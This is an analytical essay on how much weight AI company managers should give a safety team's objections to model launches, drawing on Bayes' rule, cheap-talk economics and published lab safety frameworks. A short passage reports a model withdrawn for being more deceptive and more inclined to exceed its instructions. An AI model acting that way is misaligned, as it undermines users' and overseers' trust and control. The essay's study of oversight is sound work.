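# When routine objections from internal safety teams stop carrying information

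## What a safety team's objection can tell a decision-maker

Companies that build large AI models test important new models for dangers before releasing them. The staff who run these tests or read the results sometimes object to a release, and managers then have to decide how much weight to give the objection. Usually the same team has objected before, perhaps to almost every model, and most of those models were released and did no visible harm. Managers may therefore ignore the team even when it has a real warning to give. Whether they would be wrong to dismiss an objection depends first on some elementary probability.

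An *objection* is a reviewer's statement that the company should stop, delay or change a launch for safety reasons. A *clearance* is a reviewer's statement that the launch may go ahead. Silence also counts as a clearance if the company treats it as consent. The *decision-maker* is the person or committee that decides on the launch after hearing the reviewers.

### Who tests, who advises and who decides

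OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a staged review for dangers that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff run automated tests on a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in speeding up AI research. It can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them too weak and propose other conditions. The last two count as objections. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The framework was still in force in August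 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a coming revision.

Lesser dangers go through a looser process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated tests of ability and personality, hands-on use by experienced staff, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. At that time a bad result on direct misuse could block a launch, while tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) served mostly to track progress. OpenAI committed to letting such problems block launches too. It now runs a wide range of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two models, has separate chapters on attempts to trick the models into bypassing their safeguards, on mental health, and on whether the models obey restrictions and avoid deceiving users. OpenAI's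 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that began independent evaluations of the company's models and safeguards in November 2026.

The power of a reviewer's objection varies by company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The company's leaders may decide without its participation, and the framework says the group cannot "filibuster", so a launch can proceed even if the group stays silent.

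A required sign-off reverses that default, because the launch waits until a particular person approves it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) works roughly this way. Staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on the report and any resulting deployment plans. The sections on procedures and governance don't cover what happens if the two disagree. The board, and a separate trust that helps govern the company, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk.

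With a veto, a launch goes ahead unless the veto holder stops it. OpenAI's board has a similar power, since it may reverse the leaders' decision. Google's arrangement is harder to classify. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. A refusal would stop the release, so this requirement is as strong as a veto. But the framework names no person or committee, so an outsider cannot tell whether safety reviewers or the executives responsible for the product have the power to refuse.

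Unless a reviewer can veto a launch, their objection can affect the decision only by changing the decision-maker's mind. There is a standard way to calculate how much an objection should change it.

### From an objection to a probability

Take a company that considers 100 launches, of which 5 are dangerous, meaning that they would do serious harm if they went ahead as planned. The *base rate* of danger, the share of all reviewed launches that are in fact dangerous, is then 5 percent. Nobody knows which 5. A safety team reviews all 100, and two numbers describe its habits. Its *hit rate* is the share of dangerous launches to which it objects. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe launches to which it objects. (These are made-up figures, picked for easy arithmetic.)

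Suppose the team is selective. It objects to 4 of the 5 dangerous launches and 10 of the 95 safe ones, so its hit rate is 80 percent and its false-alarm rate is about 10.5 percent. Four of its 14 objections concern dangerous launches, so the probability of danger after an objection is 29 percent. The team clears the other 86 launches, one of which is dangerous, so the probability after a clearance is 1.2 percent. The decision-maker's estimate, which starts at 5 percent, rises almost sixfold after an objection and falls to about a quarter of its starting value after a clearance.

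Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is the same count with letters in place of numbers. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, and let there be *N* launches. Then *bN* launches are dangerous, and the team objects to *hbN* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* are safe, and the team objects to *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. The probability of danger after an objection is the first group of objections divided by all the objections, and *N* cancels:

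P(danger | objection) = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

For a clearance the count runs over the launches to which the team did not object, which puts 1 − *h* in place of *h* and 1 − *f* in place of *f*:

P(danger | clearance) = (1 − *h*)*b* / [(1 − *h*)*b* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*)]

The rule is easier to understand in terms of odds. Before the review, the odds of danger are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An objection multiplies the odds by *h*/*f*, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the selective team that ratio is 7.6, and 7.6 times 1/19 gives odds of 4 to 10, which is the same 29 percent probability as before.

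Two other teams review the same 100 launches. A broad team objects to all 5 dangerous ones and to 60 of the safe ones, so its *h*/*f* is only about 1.6, and an objection raises the probability of danger only from 5 to 7.7 percent. However, all 35 launches it clears are safe. The last team always objects. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100 percent, so the ratio is 1 and an objection leaves the probability of danger at 5 percent.

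| Team | Objections per 100 launches | Danger after an objection | Danger after a clearance | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 14 | 29% | 1.2% | 0.087 |
| Broad | 65 | 7.7% | 0% | 0.032 |
| Always objects | 100 | 5% | no clearances | 0 |

Only the ratio of the two rates in the formula changes the odds, not how often the team objects. Reviewers who objected to one launch in ten at random would have a ratio of 1, so their objections would be rare but carry no information. If 60 of the 100 launches were dangerous, a team that never made a mistake would object 60 times, nearly as often as the broad team does, and every objection would be correct.

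So a raw count of objections is hard to judge without some idea of the base rate of dangerous launches, which can change. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet able to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that a coming model might meet the most serious of its thresholds for cybersecurity. Suppose such a change raises the share of dangerous launches from 5 to 20 in 100, while the broad team keeps the same habits. Its objection now implies a 28 percent chance of danger, about the same as the selective team's objection did before. A manager who learned to discount the broad team's objections in the safer period, and never revisited the discount, would be making a serious error.

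### How much information the team supplies

The last column of the table uses a measure from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. One *bit* is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If an event has probability *p*, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This equals 1 bit at even odds and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. At a base rate of 5 percent it is only 0.286 bits per launch, because a guess of "safe" would be right 95 times in 100. The information a team supplies is the average amount by which its verdicts reduce this figure.

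After the selective team objects, the probability of danger is 29 percent and the uncertainty is 0.863 bits. After a clearance, the uncertainty is 0.091 bits. The team objects 14 times in 100 and gives clearance the other 86 times, so the average uncertainty is 0.14 × 0.863 + 0.86 × 0.091, or 0.199 bits. This is 0.087 bits below the original 0.286, a reduction of about 30 percent. By the same calculation, the reduction is 0.032 bits, or about 11 percent, for the broad team and zero for the team that always objects.

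An objection from the selective team leaves the decision-maker less certain than before, because a launch that seemed almost surely safe now might well be dangerous. A good objection should raise this kind of doubt. The certainty the team provides comes mostly from its 86 clearances.

Suppose reviewers rank launches by how suspicious they look and object to everything above a bar. As a team grows more cautious, it lowers the bar and adds objections to less suspicious launches. If the broad team is the selective team with a lower bar, it still makes the original 14 objections, 4 of them to dangerous launches, and adds 51 more, of which only one is to a dangerous launch. The added objections have a danger rate of 2 percent, which is lower than the base rate. When the decision-maker cannot tell them from the original 14, the chance that any given objection concerns a dangerous launch falls from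 29 percent to 7.7 percent. *Signal dilution* is this loss of information in each objection as a team objects in less and less suspicious cases.

A team can be more informative as a whole even when each of its objections is diluted. A very reluctant team might object to only 2 of 100 launches and be right once. Its objection means a 50 percent chance of danger, a much stronger warning than any the selective team can give. But it clears 4 of the 5 dangerous launches, and its verdicts supply only about 0.025 bits per launch across all 100, fewer than the broad team's. Increasing the number of objections from 2 to 14 dilutes each one but more than triples the total information. Increasing it to 65 dilutes each one further and loses most of that gain. The best threshold for objecting is somewhere in the middle, and a team that objects as rarely as it can to keep its objections weighty has set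 it too high.

### When an objection should stop a launch

Bits don't measure what is at stake, so a decision-maker also has to compare the loss from waiting with the loss from being wrong. Let *C* be the loss from holding a launch, including revenue and the benefits that users do without, and let *L* be the loss that holding would prevent if the launch is dangerous. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected loss is *pL* from going ahead and *C* from holding. Holding has the smaller expected loss when *pL* is greater than *C*, so the rule is to hold the launch if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

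That ratio can differ enormously from one danger to another. Suppose a delay costs a company 100 million dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Against a billion dollars of harm the ratio is 10 percent. The Preparedness Framework speaks of hundreds of billions, and against 200 billion the same delay gives a ratio of one twentieth of one percent. (Dangers of that size are presumably also much rarer than 5 in 100, so a tiny ratio does not settle the question alone.)

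At a ratio of 10 percent, the company in the example should launch by default, since the base rate is only 5 percent. The selective team's objection raises the probability to 29 percent, so the decision-maker should heed it. The broad team's objection raises it to only 7.7 percent, which is still below 10 percent. A decision-maker who knows the broad team's record is therefore acting rationally by launching despite every objection, even though the team never misses a danger and the company will suffer all five disasters.

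This uncomfortable result comes abruptly. If the broad team catches every dangerous launch, it can object to 44 safe ones and still clear the 10 percent line, because 5 of its 49 objections, or 10.2 percent, are right. With 46 false alarms the share falls below 10 percent, so two more mistakes take the team from being heeded every time to being ignored every time. The company loses less at that point than the team does. If a dangerous launch counts as a loss of 100 units and a hold as a loss of 10, launching everything loses 500 units. Heeding the team with 44 false alarms means 49 holds, a loss of 490 units, so its advice was saving only 10 units just before it was ignored. The team loses its influence suddenly, but its value to a well-informed decision-maker had already been falling gradually towards zero.

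At a ratio of 3 percent, the base rate of 5 percent is now above the threshold, so the company should hold every launch unless it learns something reassuring. Only a clearance can change that decision, since an objection from either team merely confirms it. The broad team gives 35 clearances, all sound, which let the company go ahead with 35 launches it would otherwise have held needlessly. Anyone who judged this team by its objections alone would miss that benefit and call the team useless.

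Some of OpenAI's procedures work this way. OpenAI notes that some of its tests can help to rule out a dangerous ability but cannot establish that a model has it. Like the broad team's verdicts, their results are much more informative when they are reassuring than when they are alarming. The company has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, without direct evidence that they had. It applies a hold by default to training and testing, if not to launches. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. Accepting many false alarms makes sense there because a pause does little harm compared with an AI system loose on outside networks.

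The next table gives the total loss over 100 launches at three ratios, for a decision-maker who knows each team's record and makes the best use of it. Each dangerous launch that goes ahead again counts as 100 units of harm.

| Advice available | Hold costs 10 (ratio 10%) | Hold costs 3 (ratio 3%) | Hold costs 1 (ratio 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a team that always objects | 500 | 300 | 100 |
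| Selective team | 240 | 142 | 100 |
| Broad team | 500 | 195 | 65 |

In the right-hand column, where the ratio is 1 percent, a rational decision-maker ignores the selective team. Its clearances leave a 1.2 percent chance of danger, which is too high when a hold does so little harm by comparison, so the company would hold every launch whatever the team reported. With the broad team, 35 launches can still go ahead. The broad team becomes the more useful one once the ratio falls below about 2 percent, although it supplies barely a third as much information in bits. Frequent objections can therefore still be useful. A team that objects to two launches in three may be a nuisance or the most valuable reviewer the company could hire, depending on the stakes as much as on the team.

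If the reviewers have a veto and the ratio is 10 percent, the broad team would stop 65 launches at 10 units each, for a total of 650 units. That is 150 more than with no safety team. The decision-maker cannot ignore the objections, and so has a motive to remove the veto or route launches around it.

A decision-maker can also choose something between launching and holding, such as another week of testing or a release to a limited set of users. These options are less disruptive than an indefinite delay, so an objection should succeed at a lower ratio. If the extra test would reliably catch the danger and is a tenth as disruptive as a full hold, a 7.7 percent chance of danger is ample reason to run it. OpenAI asks its advisory group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. This may partly be pressure on the reviewers to go easy, but it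 could also let a broad team keep some influence in a company that would never hold a launch on its word alone.

### The fact of an objection and its content

So far we have assumed that the decision-maker knows only that the team objected. Real objections come with reasons, which can be informative even when the fact that the team objected is not.

The verdicts of a team that always objects supply zero bits, but the evidence it attaches can still be informative. If the team attaches a failed test in 14 cases, and these are the same 14 cases the selective team would have objected to, a decision-maker who reads the attachments gets the selective team's full 0.087 bits, even though the first team still objects every time.

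Most of the harm in signal dilution comes from using the same word for strong and weak suspicions, so even a crude mark of seriousness helps a lot. If the broad team labels its 14 strongest objections "serious" and the other 51 "minor", a serious objection again means a 29 percent chance of danger, a minor one means 2 percent, and a clearance means none. The three grades together supply about 0.095 bits, slightly more than the selective team and about three times what the broad team supplied without labels. At a ratio of 10 or 3 percent, the decision-maker acts only on the serious objections and gets the selective team's results. At 1 percent, the decision-maker acts on all 65 and gets the broad team's results. The graded team therefore matches the best entry in every column of the table, with the same reviewers and the same launches.

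An objection's content can also change the other terms of the decision rule. If an objection identifies a harm five times worse than the decision-maker had supposed, a ratio of 10 percent falls to 2 percent, and the broad team's 7.7 percent becomes sufficient. An objection that proposes an easy fix is less burdensome to act on. AI companies' written rules make some room for such content. The safeguards report that goes to OpenAI's advisory group should set out how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains, and where the information is weak. Anthropic sends the internal criticism of its risk report to the chief executive along with the report, and later to the board, so that they can read the argument as well as the outcome.

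Two decisions at OpenAI show the difference. Before an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because test scores and user trials were good, then withdrew it within days and called the launch a mistake. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In that case, OpenAI's head of safety systems could point to poor results on particular tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Two cases cannot show that specific findings generally prevail over vague ones, but they illustrate what each kind of objection depends on. A test result can persuade someone who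 knows nothing about the tester, whereas a feeling that something is off has hardly any content, so its weight depends on the tester's record. Such a feeling might justify a delay if the testers seldom report one, but it tells a decision-maker nothing if they report it about every model.

The content of an objection can still fail to inform a decision-maker in two ways. First, the decision-maker has to read it, which is a poor use of time when few objections flag a dangerous launch. The selective team flags one for every 3.5 objections, the broad team one for every 13, and the team that always objects one for every 20. Somewhere along that range a busy executive may stop opening the files, and then learns only that the team objected, even when the warning is well documented. Second, a team that wants more caution than its superiors do has a reason to label every objection "serious", and nothing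 prevents it from doing so. If its superiors know that, they learn little from the label unless they can check the evidence behind it.

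## How a team's known leaning towards caution limits what it can say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out economists' basic model of how much an adviser can convey when everyone knows that the adviser has a reason to exaggerate. The model covers *cheap talk*, which is advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving, that nobody can check and that binds nobody.

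In the simplest version, a launch has a risk *r* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The safety team sees *r* and sends a message to the decision-maker, who does not see *r*. The decision-maker then chooses a level of caution *a* on the same scale, such as the length of a delay or the strength of the safeguards, and the game ends. The decision-maker wants caution to match risk, so its loss is (*a* − *r*)². The team wants somewhat more caution, so its loss is (*a* − *r* − *b*)² and its ideal level is *r* + *b*. Both sides know *b*, the team's *bias*, which is how much more caution the team wants than the decision-maker does given the same facts.

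"Bias" here means only that a team's preferences differ from its managers'. A company doesn't bear all the harm that a dangerous model does to outsiders, so a team that counts this harm in full is biased in this sense but may be closer than its managers to what the public would want.

### Why exact reports unravel

Suppose the bias is 0.12, the team reports exact numbers, and the decision-maker believes them. If a launch has a risk of 0.40, the team wants caution of 0.52 and can get it by reporting 0.52. A decision-maker who expects this will subtract 0.12 from every report, but then the team has a reason to report 0.64. No discount ends this escalation, because whenever the decision-maker can work out the exact risk from the message, the team would rather send the message meant for a launch that is 0.12 riskier.

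Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the team only ever says "low risk" or "high risk" and switches from one to the other at some level *t*. After "low risk" the decision-maker knows only that *r* lies between 0 and *t*, so the best response is the midpoint, *t*/2. After "high risk" it is (1 + *t*)/2. The team has no reason to misreport if, exactly at the switching point, it is indifferent between these two responses. That happens when its ideal, *t* + *b*, lies halfway between them:

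*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2]

This gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*, so a team with a bias of 0.12 switches from "low risk" to "high risk" at a risk of 0.26. The decision-maker responds to "low risk" with caution of 0.13 and to "high risk" with 0.63. At a risk of 0.25 the team would like caution of 0.37. It wants to exaggerate a little, but it says "low risk" because 0.37 is slightly nearer to 0.13 than to 0.63. At a risk of 0.27 it would like caution of 0.39, which is slightly nearer to 0.63, so it says "high risk".

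Economists call such a pair of habits an *equilibrium*, because neither side can gain by changing its own habit while the other keeps to theirs. With more than two ranges the same condition holds at every boundary, and it makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*. The widening uses up the scale, so only a limited number of ranges will fit. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the derivation in full. The largest possible number is the smallest integer that is at least

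−½ + ½ √(1 + 2/*b*)

| Bias *b* | Most ranges possible | Share of launches in the top range | Decision-maker's expected loss with the team's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 49% | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 65% | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 74% | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 0.083 |

From a bias of 0.25 upwards a single range covers everything, and the team's message has no content. (The original proof that equilibria of this kind exist contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired. The theorem itself was correct.)

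The table shows the best that the two sides can do, and they may do worse. There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the decision-maker ignores the team and the team therefore has no reason to choose its words carefully, which leaves both sides worse off. At a bias of 0.12, the team's own expected loss is about 0.050 when it gives two-word advice and 0.098 when it babbles. The loss would be only 0.014 if the decision-maker could trust the team to give exact numbers, so the team is hurt by its own temptation to exaggerate. Neither side can end the babbling by changing its behavior alone, because the decision-maker learns nothing from reading carelessly chosen objections and the team has no influence while its objections are ignored. Two companies with equally skilled and equally cautious teams could therefore end up with very different levels of trust.

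### Frequent objections from a modest difference in values

With a bias of 0.12, the team calls about 74 percent of launches "high risk," which counts here as an objection, and the rest "low risk." A team with exactly the decision-maker's values and the same two phrases would switch from "low risk" to "high risk" at 0.5 and object to half. The other 24 percentage points come entirely from a small difference in values, so a manager would be mistaken to take the high count as a sign that the team is careless or bad at reading test results.

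A clearance is rarer than an objection and more precise. It narrows the risk to a band 0.26 wide, while an objection narrows it only to a band 0.74 wide. Without advice, the decision-maker would choose a caution level of 0.50. An objection raises it to 0.63, and a clearance lowers it to 0.13.

The 74 percent is not a forecast for any real company, because it depends on every level of risk being equally likely. The model also lets the decision-maker choose any degree of caution, while many launch decisions come down to yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, analyse yes-or-no decisions. Their adviser leans towards acceptance, like a loan officer who earns more when a loan goes through, so their results have to be turned round to fit a cautious safety team. Turned round, they imply that a company that would launch by default should follow the team's objections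 while its bias is below a certain cutoff, and should ignore them all above it. A company that would hold by default should always follow the team's clearances, however large the bias, because a team so reluctant to clear anything must have seen strong evidence when it does. (This assumes that the evidence is sometimes nearly conclusive.)

In the earlier example, a company reviews 100 launches, 5 of them dangerous, and should hold a launch if the probability of danger is above 10 percent. Now the team sees a suspicion score *s* between 0 and 1 for each launch. The probability density of the score is 2*s* for dangerous launches and 2(1 − *s*) for safe ones. Garfagnini and colleagues use the same two densities in their simplest example.

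| How bad the team thinks a disaster is, compared with its managers | Objections per 100 launches | Danger after an objection | Should managers follow the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 13 | 21.6% | Yes |
| Three times as bad | 39 | 10.8% | Yes |
| Four times as bad | 47 | 9.4% | No |

All three teams see the same evidence and interpret it perfectly. The team in the middle row objects three times as often as its managers would in its place, yet the managers should still follow its advice every time. The team in the bottom row is only slightly more cautious, but it should have no influence. Too many false alarms caused the same sudden loss of influence earlier, but here a disagreement about how bad a disaster would be is enough.

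### When an adviser speaks against their own leaning

When a team is known to lean towards caution, people expect it to object. Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) showed that a rational decision-maker may still do best to use a biased source, even when it is no easier to consult than a neutral one. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

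For example, a product manager who likes launching things might object to only one launch in 100, a dangerous one. (The figures are again invented.) The objection raises the probability of danger from 5 percent to certainty. If a hold costs 10 units and a disaster 100, the company launches by default, and listening to the product manager cuts its total loss from 500 to 410. The product manager misses four of the five dangerous launches but is still more useful to this company than the broad team, which objects to 65 launches, including all five dangerous ones, and changes no decisions. If a hold costs only 3 units, the company holds by default and the broad team is more useful. The product manager's approval still leaves a 4 percent chance of danger, which is too high for a launch, while the broad team's clearances let 35 launches go ahead safely.

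The adviser who can change a decision is often one who shares the decision-maker's inclination but argues against it this time. An executive inclined to launch should therefore give more weight to a warning from an enthusiast than to the same warning from the safety team. Consulting only people who share one's inclination can even be a reasonable way to find out when the news is really bad, though it looks like a way to avoid bad news. It is also risky, because enthusiasts seldom look for the evidence that would make them object.

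A decision-maker should not automatically prefer a neutral adviser who knows less. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an adviser with similar aims, a better-informed adviser with a larger bias, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to stop consulting the like-minded one, because this keeps the better-informed adviser truthful.

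### Giving the decision to the team

The team is vague because it is trying to steer someone else's choice. If it made the choice itself, it could use everything it knows. Dessein (2002) found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a decision-maker does better to hand the decision to the informed party than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

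At a bias of 0.12, a team in charge would set caution at *r* + 0.12 every time. (The model allows values above 1.) The decision-maker's loss is then 0.12², or about 0.014, compared with 0.035 if the team only advises and 0.083 with no information at all. The loss is lowest with the team in charge because it makes the same moderate error on every launch, whereas vague advice leads to large errors on many of them. In this version of the model, handing over the decision is better than taking advice until the bias reaches about 0.29, even though the team's advice is already worthless above 0.25.

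Dessein also found that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict is extreme. A team that needs approval has to propose something its superiors will accept, so it is again trying to influence them instead of simply acting on what it knows.

The advantage of delegation is much less clear when the decision is a plain yes or no. Garfagnini and colleagues found that if the bias is below the cutoff, delegation and advice lead to the same result, since the decision-maker would follow every recommendation anyway. Above the cutoff, the decision-maker should keep the decision. If the decision-maker has independent evidence about the project, advice is better than delegation because it lets both sides' evidence count. The case for handing power to a safety team is therefore strongest for choices that come in degrees and depend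 mainly on what the team knows, such as how much testing to run or how strict a safeguard should be. It is weaker for the decision to launch, at least from the company's point of view. If the company undercounts harm to outsiders, the public might still prefer that the team decide.

### Evidence that managers can check

All these limits apply to messages that nobody can verify. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which an adviser may withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Ruling out lies in this way can remove these limits entirely.

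Suppose the team has a test result that proves the exact risk of a launch, and it can either show the result or say nothing. Because it wants caution, it might hide any result below 0.30. The decision-maker would then take silence to mean an average risk of about 0.15. But a team with a result of 0.25 doesn't want the decision-maker to act as if the risk were 0.15, so it shows the result. Every other team with a result above 0.15 does the same. Silence now implies a risk between 0 and 0.15, or 0.075 on average, so teams with results above 0.075 also prefer to show them. This continues until silence implies no risk and every team shows its result. The decision-maker therefore learns the exact risk whether the team's bias is 0.12 or 0.50.

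When a team known to lean towards caution reports nothing, a decision-maker can infer that the result was reassuring only if they know the team has one. If the team might not have run the test, the decision-maker can't tell what its silence means, and the team can withhold reassuring results. With a rule that fixes in advance which tests the team will run, it can no longer explain its silence by saying it didn't run the test.

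In practice, a safety objection mixes checkable evidence with judgement. Anyone with access to GPT-6.1 Astra could check the test scores that counted against it. But it takes judgement to say what those scores imply about the model's behaviour once millions of people use it, or how much risk comes from dangers nobody has thought to test for. A team's known leaning towards caution should hardly affect how managers read the scores, but it will affect how they read the team's judgement, and assessing the most serious dangers may depend most on judgement.

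If the evidence can be checked, a company might even want partisans. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask why an organisation would pay advocates for opposite sides when it could employ one neutral investigator. Collecting evidence takes effort, and in their model the investigators' pay can depend only on the decision. If one investigator looks for reasons both to launch and to hold, and finds strong ones on each side, the reasons cancel out and the company does what it would have done if the investigator had found nothing. The investigator then earns the same for thorough work as for none. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes their way, avoid this problem because each gains by finding evidence for their own side.

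A safety team that acts as an advocate for caution will object to nearly everything, much as a defence lawyer asks for an acquittal in nearly every case, so managers should judge it by the evidence it finds. But this works only if each side has a capable advocate and someone reasonably impartial decides between them. AI companies have plenty of people who will argue for a launch, but their chief executives may not be impartial, because they have revenue targets and competitors to think about.

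### How people behave in the adviser's role

People in laboratory experiments tend to reveal more than the cheap-talk model predicts. Cai and Wang found this in 2006 when they tested the model directly. They also found that people revealed less as the two sides' interests diverged, as the model predicts. People likely reveal more than predicted partly because some of them dislike lying even when it would benefit them. Kartik's work shows that advisers can convey more if lying has a downside for them.

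*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment in which 466 people at the University of Amsterdam played managers and workers. The worker knew which of four situations applied, and the manager chose one of three projects. In three of the situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The probability of this conflict was 25, 40 or 60 percent. The experimenters shuffled the pairs every round and kept them anonymous, so no worker could build up a track record.

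Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's and nearly always misled the manager when they conflicted. They admitted the conflict or declined to advise in only 2 to 12 percent of the cases where interests conflicted. Under the standard theory, messages should carry no information when the chance of conflict is 60 percent, and managers should ignore them. But the statistical association between situation and message, on a scale from 0 to 1, was still 0.67, compared with 0.74 when conflict was least likely. The association between the message and the manager's choice was 0.41. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of trusting managers could be enough to produce this pattern, because it gives calculating workers a reason to keep the messages meaningful.

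At the highest level of conflict, the managers earned less on average by listening than they would have by ignoring every message and always choosing the same project. So people may keep heeding a biased adviser for longer than they should, which is the opposite of the worry that managers will tune out a cautious safety team too soon.

Managers were also reluctant to give up control. They kept the decision in 63 to 71 percent of cases when they could delegate with restrictions. When full delegation was the only alternative, they kept it in 85 percent of cases at a 40 percent chance of conflict and in 94 percent at a 60 percent chance. This doesn't contradict Dessein, because delegation has no clear theoretical advantage in this game. But in a 2012 experiment by Lai and Lim, many managers refused to delegate even when, in theory, they should have.

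Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the adviser's role and told each one the true state, its bias and the payoffs. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, their messages held about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. In theory such exaggeration isn't stable, but here the receiver was a statistical procedure that learned what the numbers meant and corrected for the constant excess. Vague ranges would have left the models worse off against such a receiver, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave if vagueness benefited them. It does illustrate that a report can be inflated without losing information. If every risk estimate from a safety team is too high by the same known amount, a manager can subtract the excess and recover the true estimate. Information is lost when the team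 gives the same top rating to launches with different risks.

Managers in a real company seldom know a team's excess caution so exactly. In the yes-or-no example, a manager would wrongly ignore every objection if they thought the team counted a disaster as four times as bad when it actually counted it as three times as bad. But uncertainty about the bias can also help the team. If the two sides disagree only about certain launches, and only the team can tell which ones, the team can be truthful about the rest, as most of the workers in Amsterdam were.

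The model's other large simplification is that the two sides meet only once, so the team has no reputation to protect. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an adviser and a decision-maker who face a series of new problems and learn the truth after each. The decision-maker could in principle keep the advice honest by threatening to ignore the adviser forever after one lie, but the threat is not very believable, because both sides would soon prefer to start talking again. In arrangements that avoid this problem, the decision-maker gets truthful advice by giving the adviser part of what the adviser wants, and loses more by doing so when the adviser's bias is larger. A manager who wants exact risk estimates from a cautious team may therefore have to accept somewhat more caution than the estimates alone would justify.

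## How past objections change the weight of the next one

Managers who work with the same safety team for years can judge it by its record. The team's *reputation* is their current belief, based on that record, about what kind of adviser the team is. This belief determines how much weight they give its next objection. A team that expects to review more launches therefore has to consider how today's objection will affect its reputation, and this can change what it is willing to say.

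### What a run of objections reveals

Suppose a new manager sees only the safety team's verdicts and can't tell whether it is the selective team from the 100-launch example, which objects to 14 percent of launches, or the team that always objects. The manager gives each possibility a 50 percent chance. Then the team objects to the first launch. The selective team would object 14 percent of the time and the other team every time, so the odds that this team is selective fall from 1:1 to 0.14:1, a probability of 12 percent. A second objection multiplies the odds by 0.14 again, which lowers the probability to about 2 percent. If the team ever clears a launch, the manager can conclude that it is the selective team, however many times it objected before.

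| Team's record so far | Chance that the team is selective | Probability of danger if it objects to the next launch |
|---|---|---|
| No verdicts yet | 50% | 7.9% |
| One objection | 12% | 5.5% |
| Two objections | 2% | 5.1% |
| At least one clearance | 100% | 29% |

A third objection in a row barely raises the manager's estimate of the danger above the base rate of 5 percent. If the team is selective and its first two launches happened to be suspicious, the estimate should rise to the 29 percent in the bottom row. The team can convince the manager to use that higher estimate only by clearing a launch.

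A clearance is this powerful only because the indiscriminate team never gives one. If that team objected to 95 percent of launches instead of all of them, a single clearance would still raise the manager's confidence that they are dealing with the selective team from 50 to 95 percent. If two objections came first, the same clearance would bring that confidence back up to only 27 percent.

All of this assumes that 5 percent of launches are dangerous. If half were, the selective team would object to 45 percent of launches, and after two objections in a row, the chance that the team is selective would be 17 percent instead of 2 percent. A run of objections can come from an indiscriminate team or from a dangerous line of products. Managers seldom know how often launches of a new kind of model are dangerous well enough to tell which.

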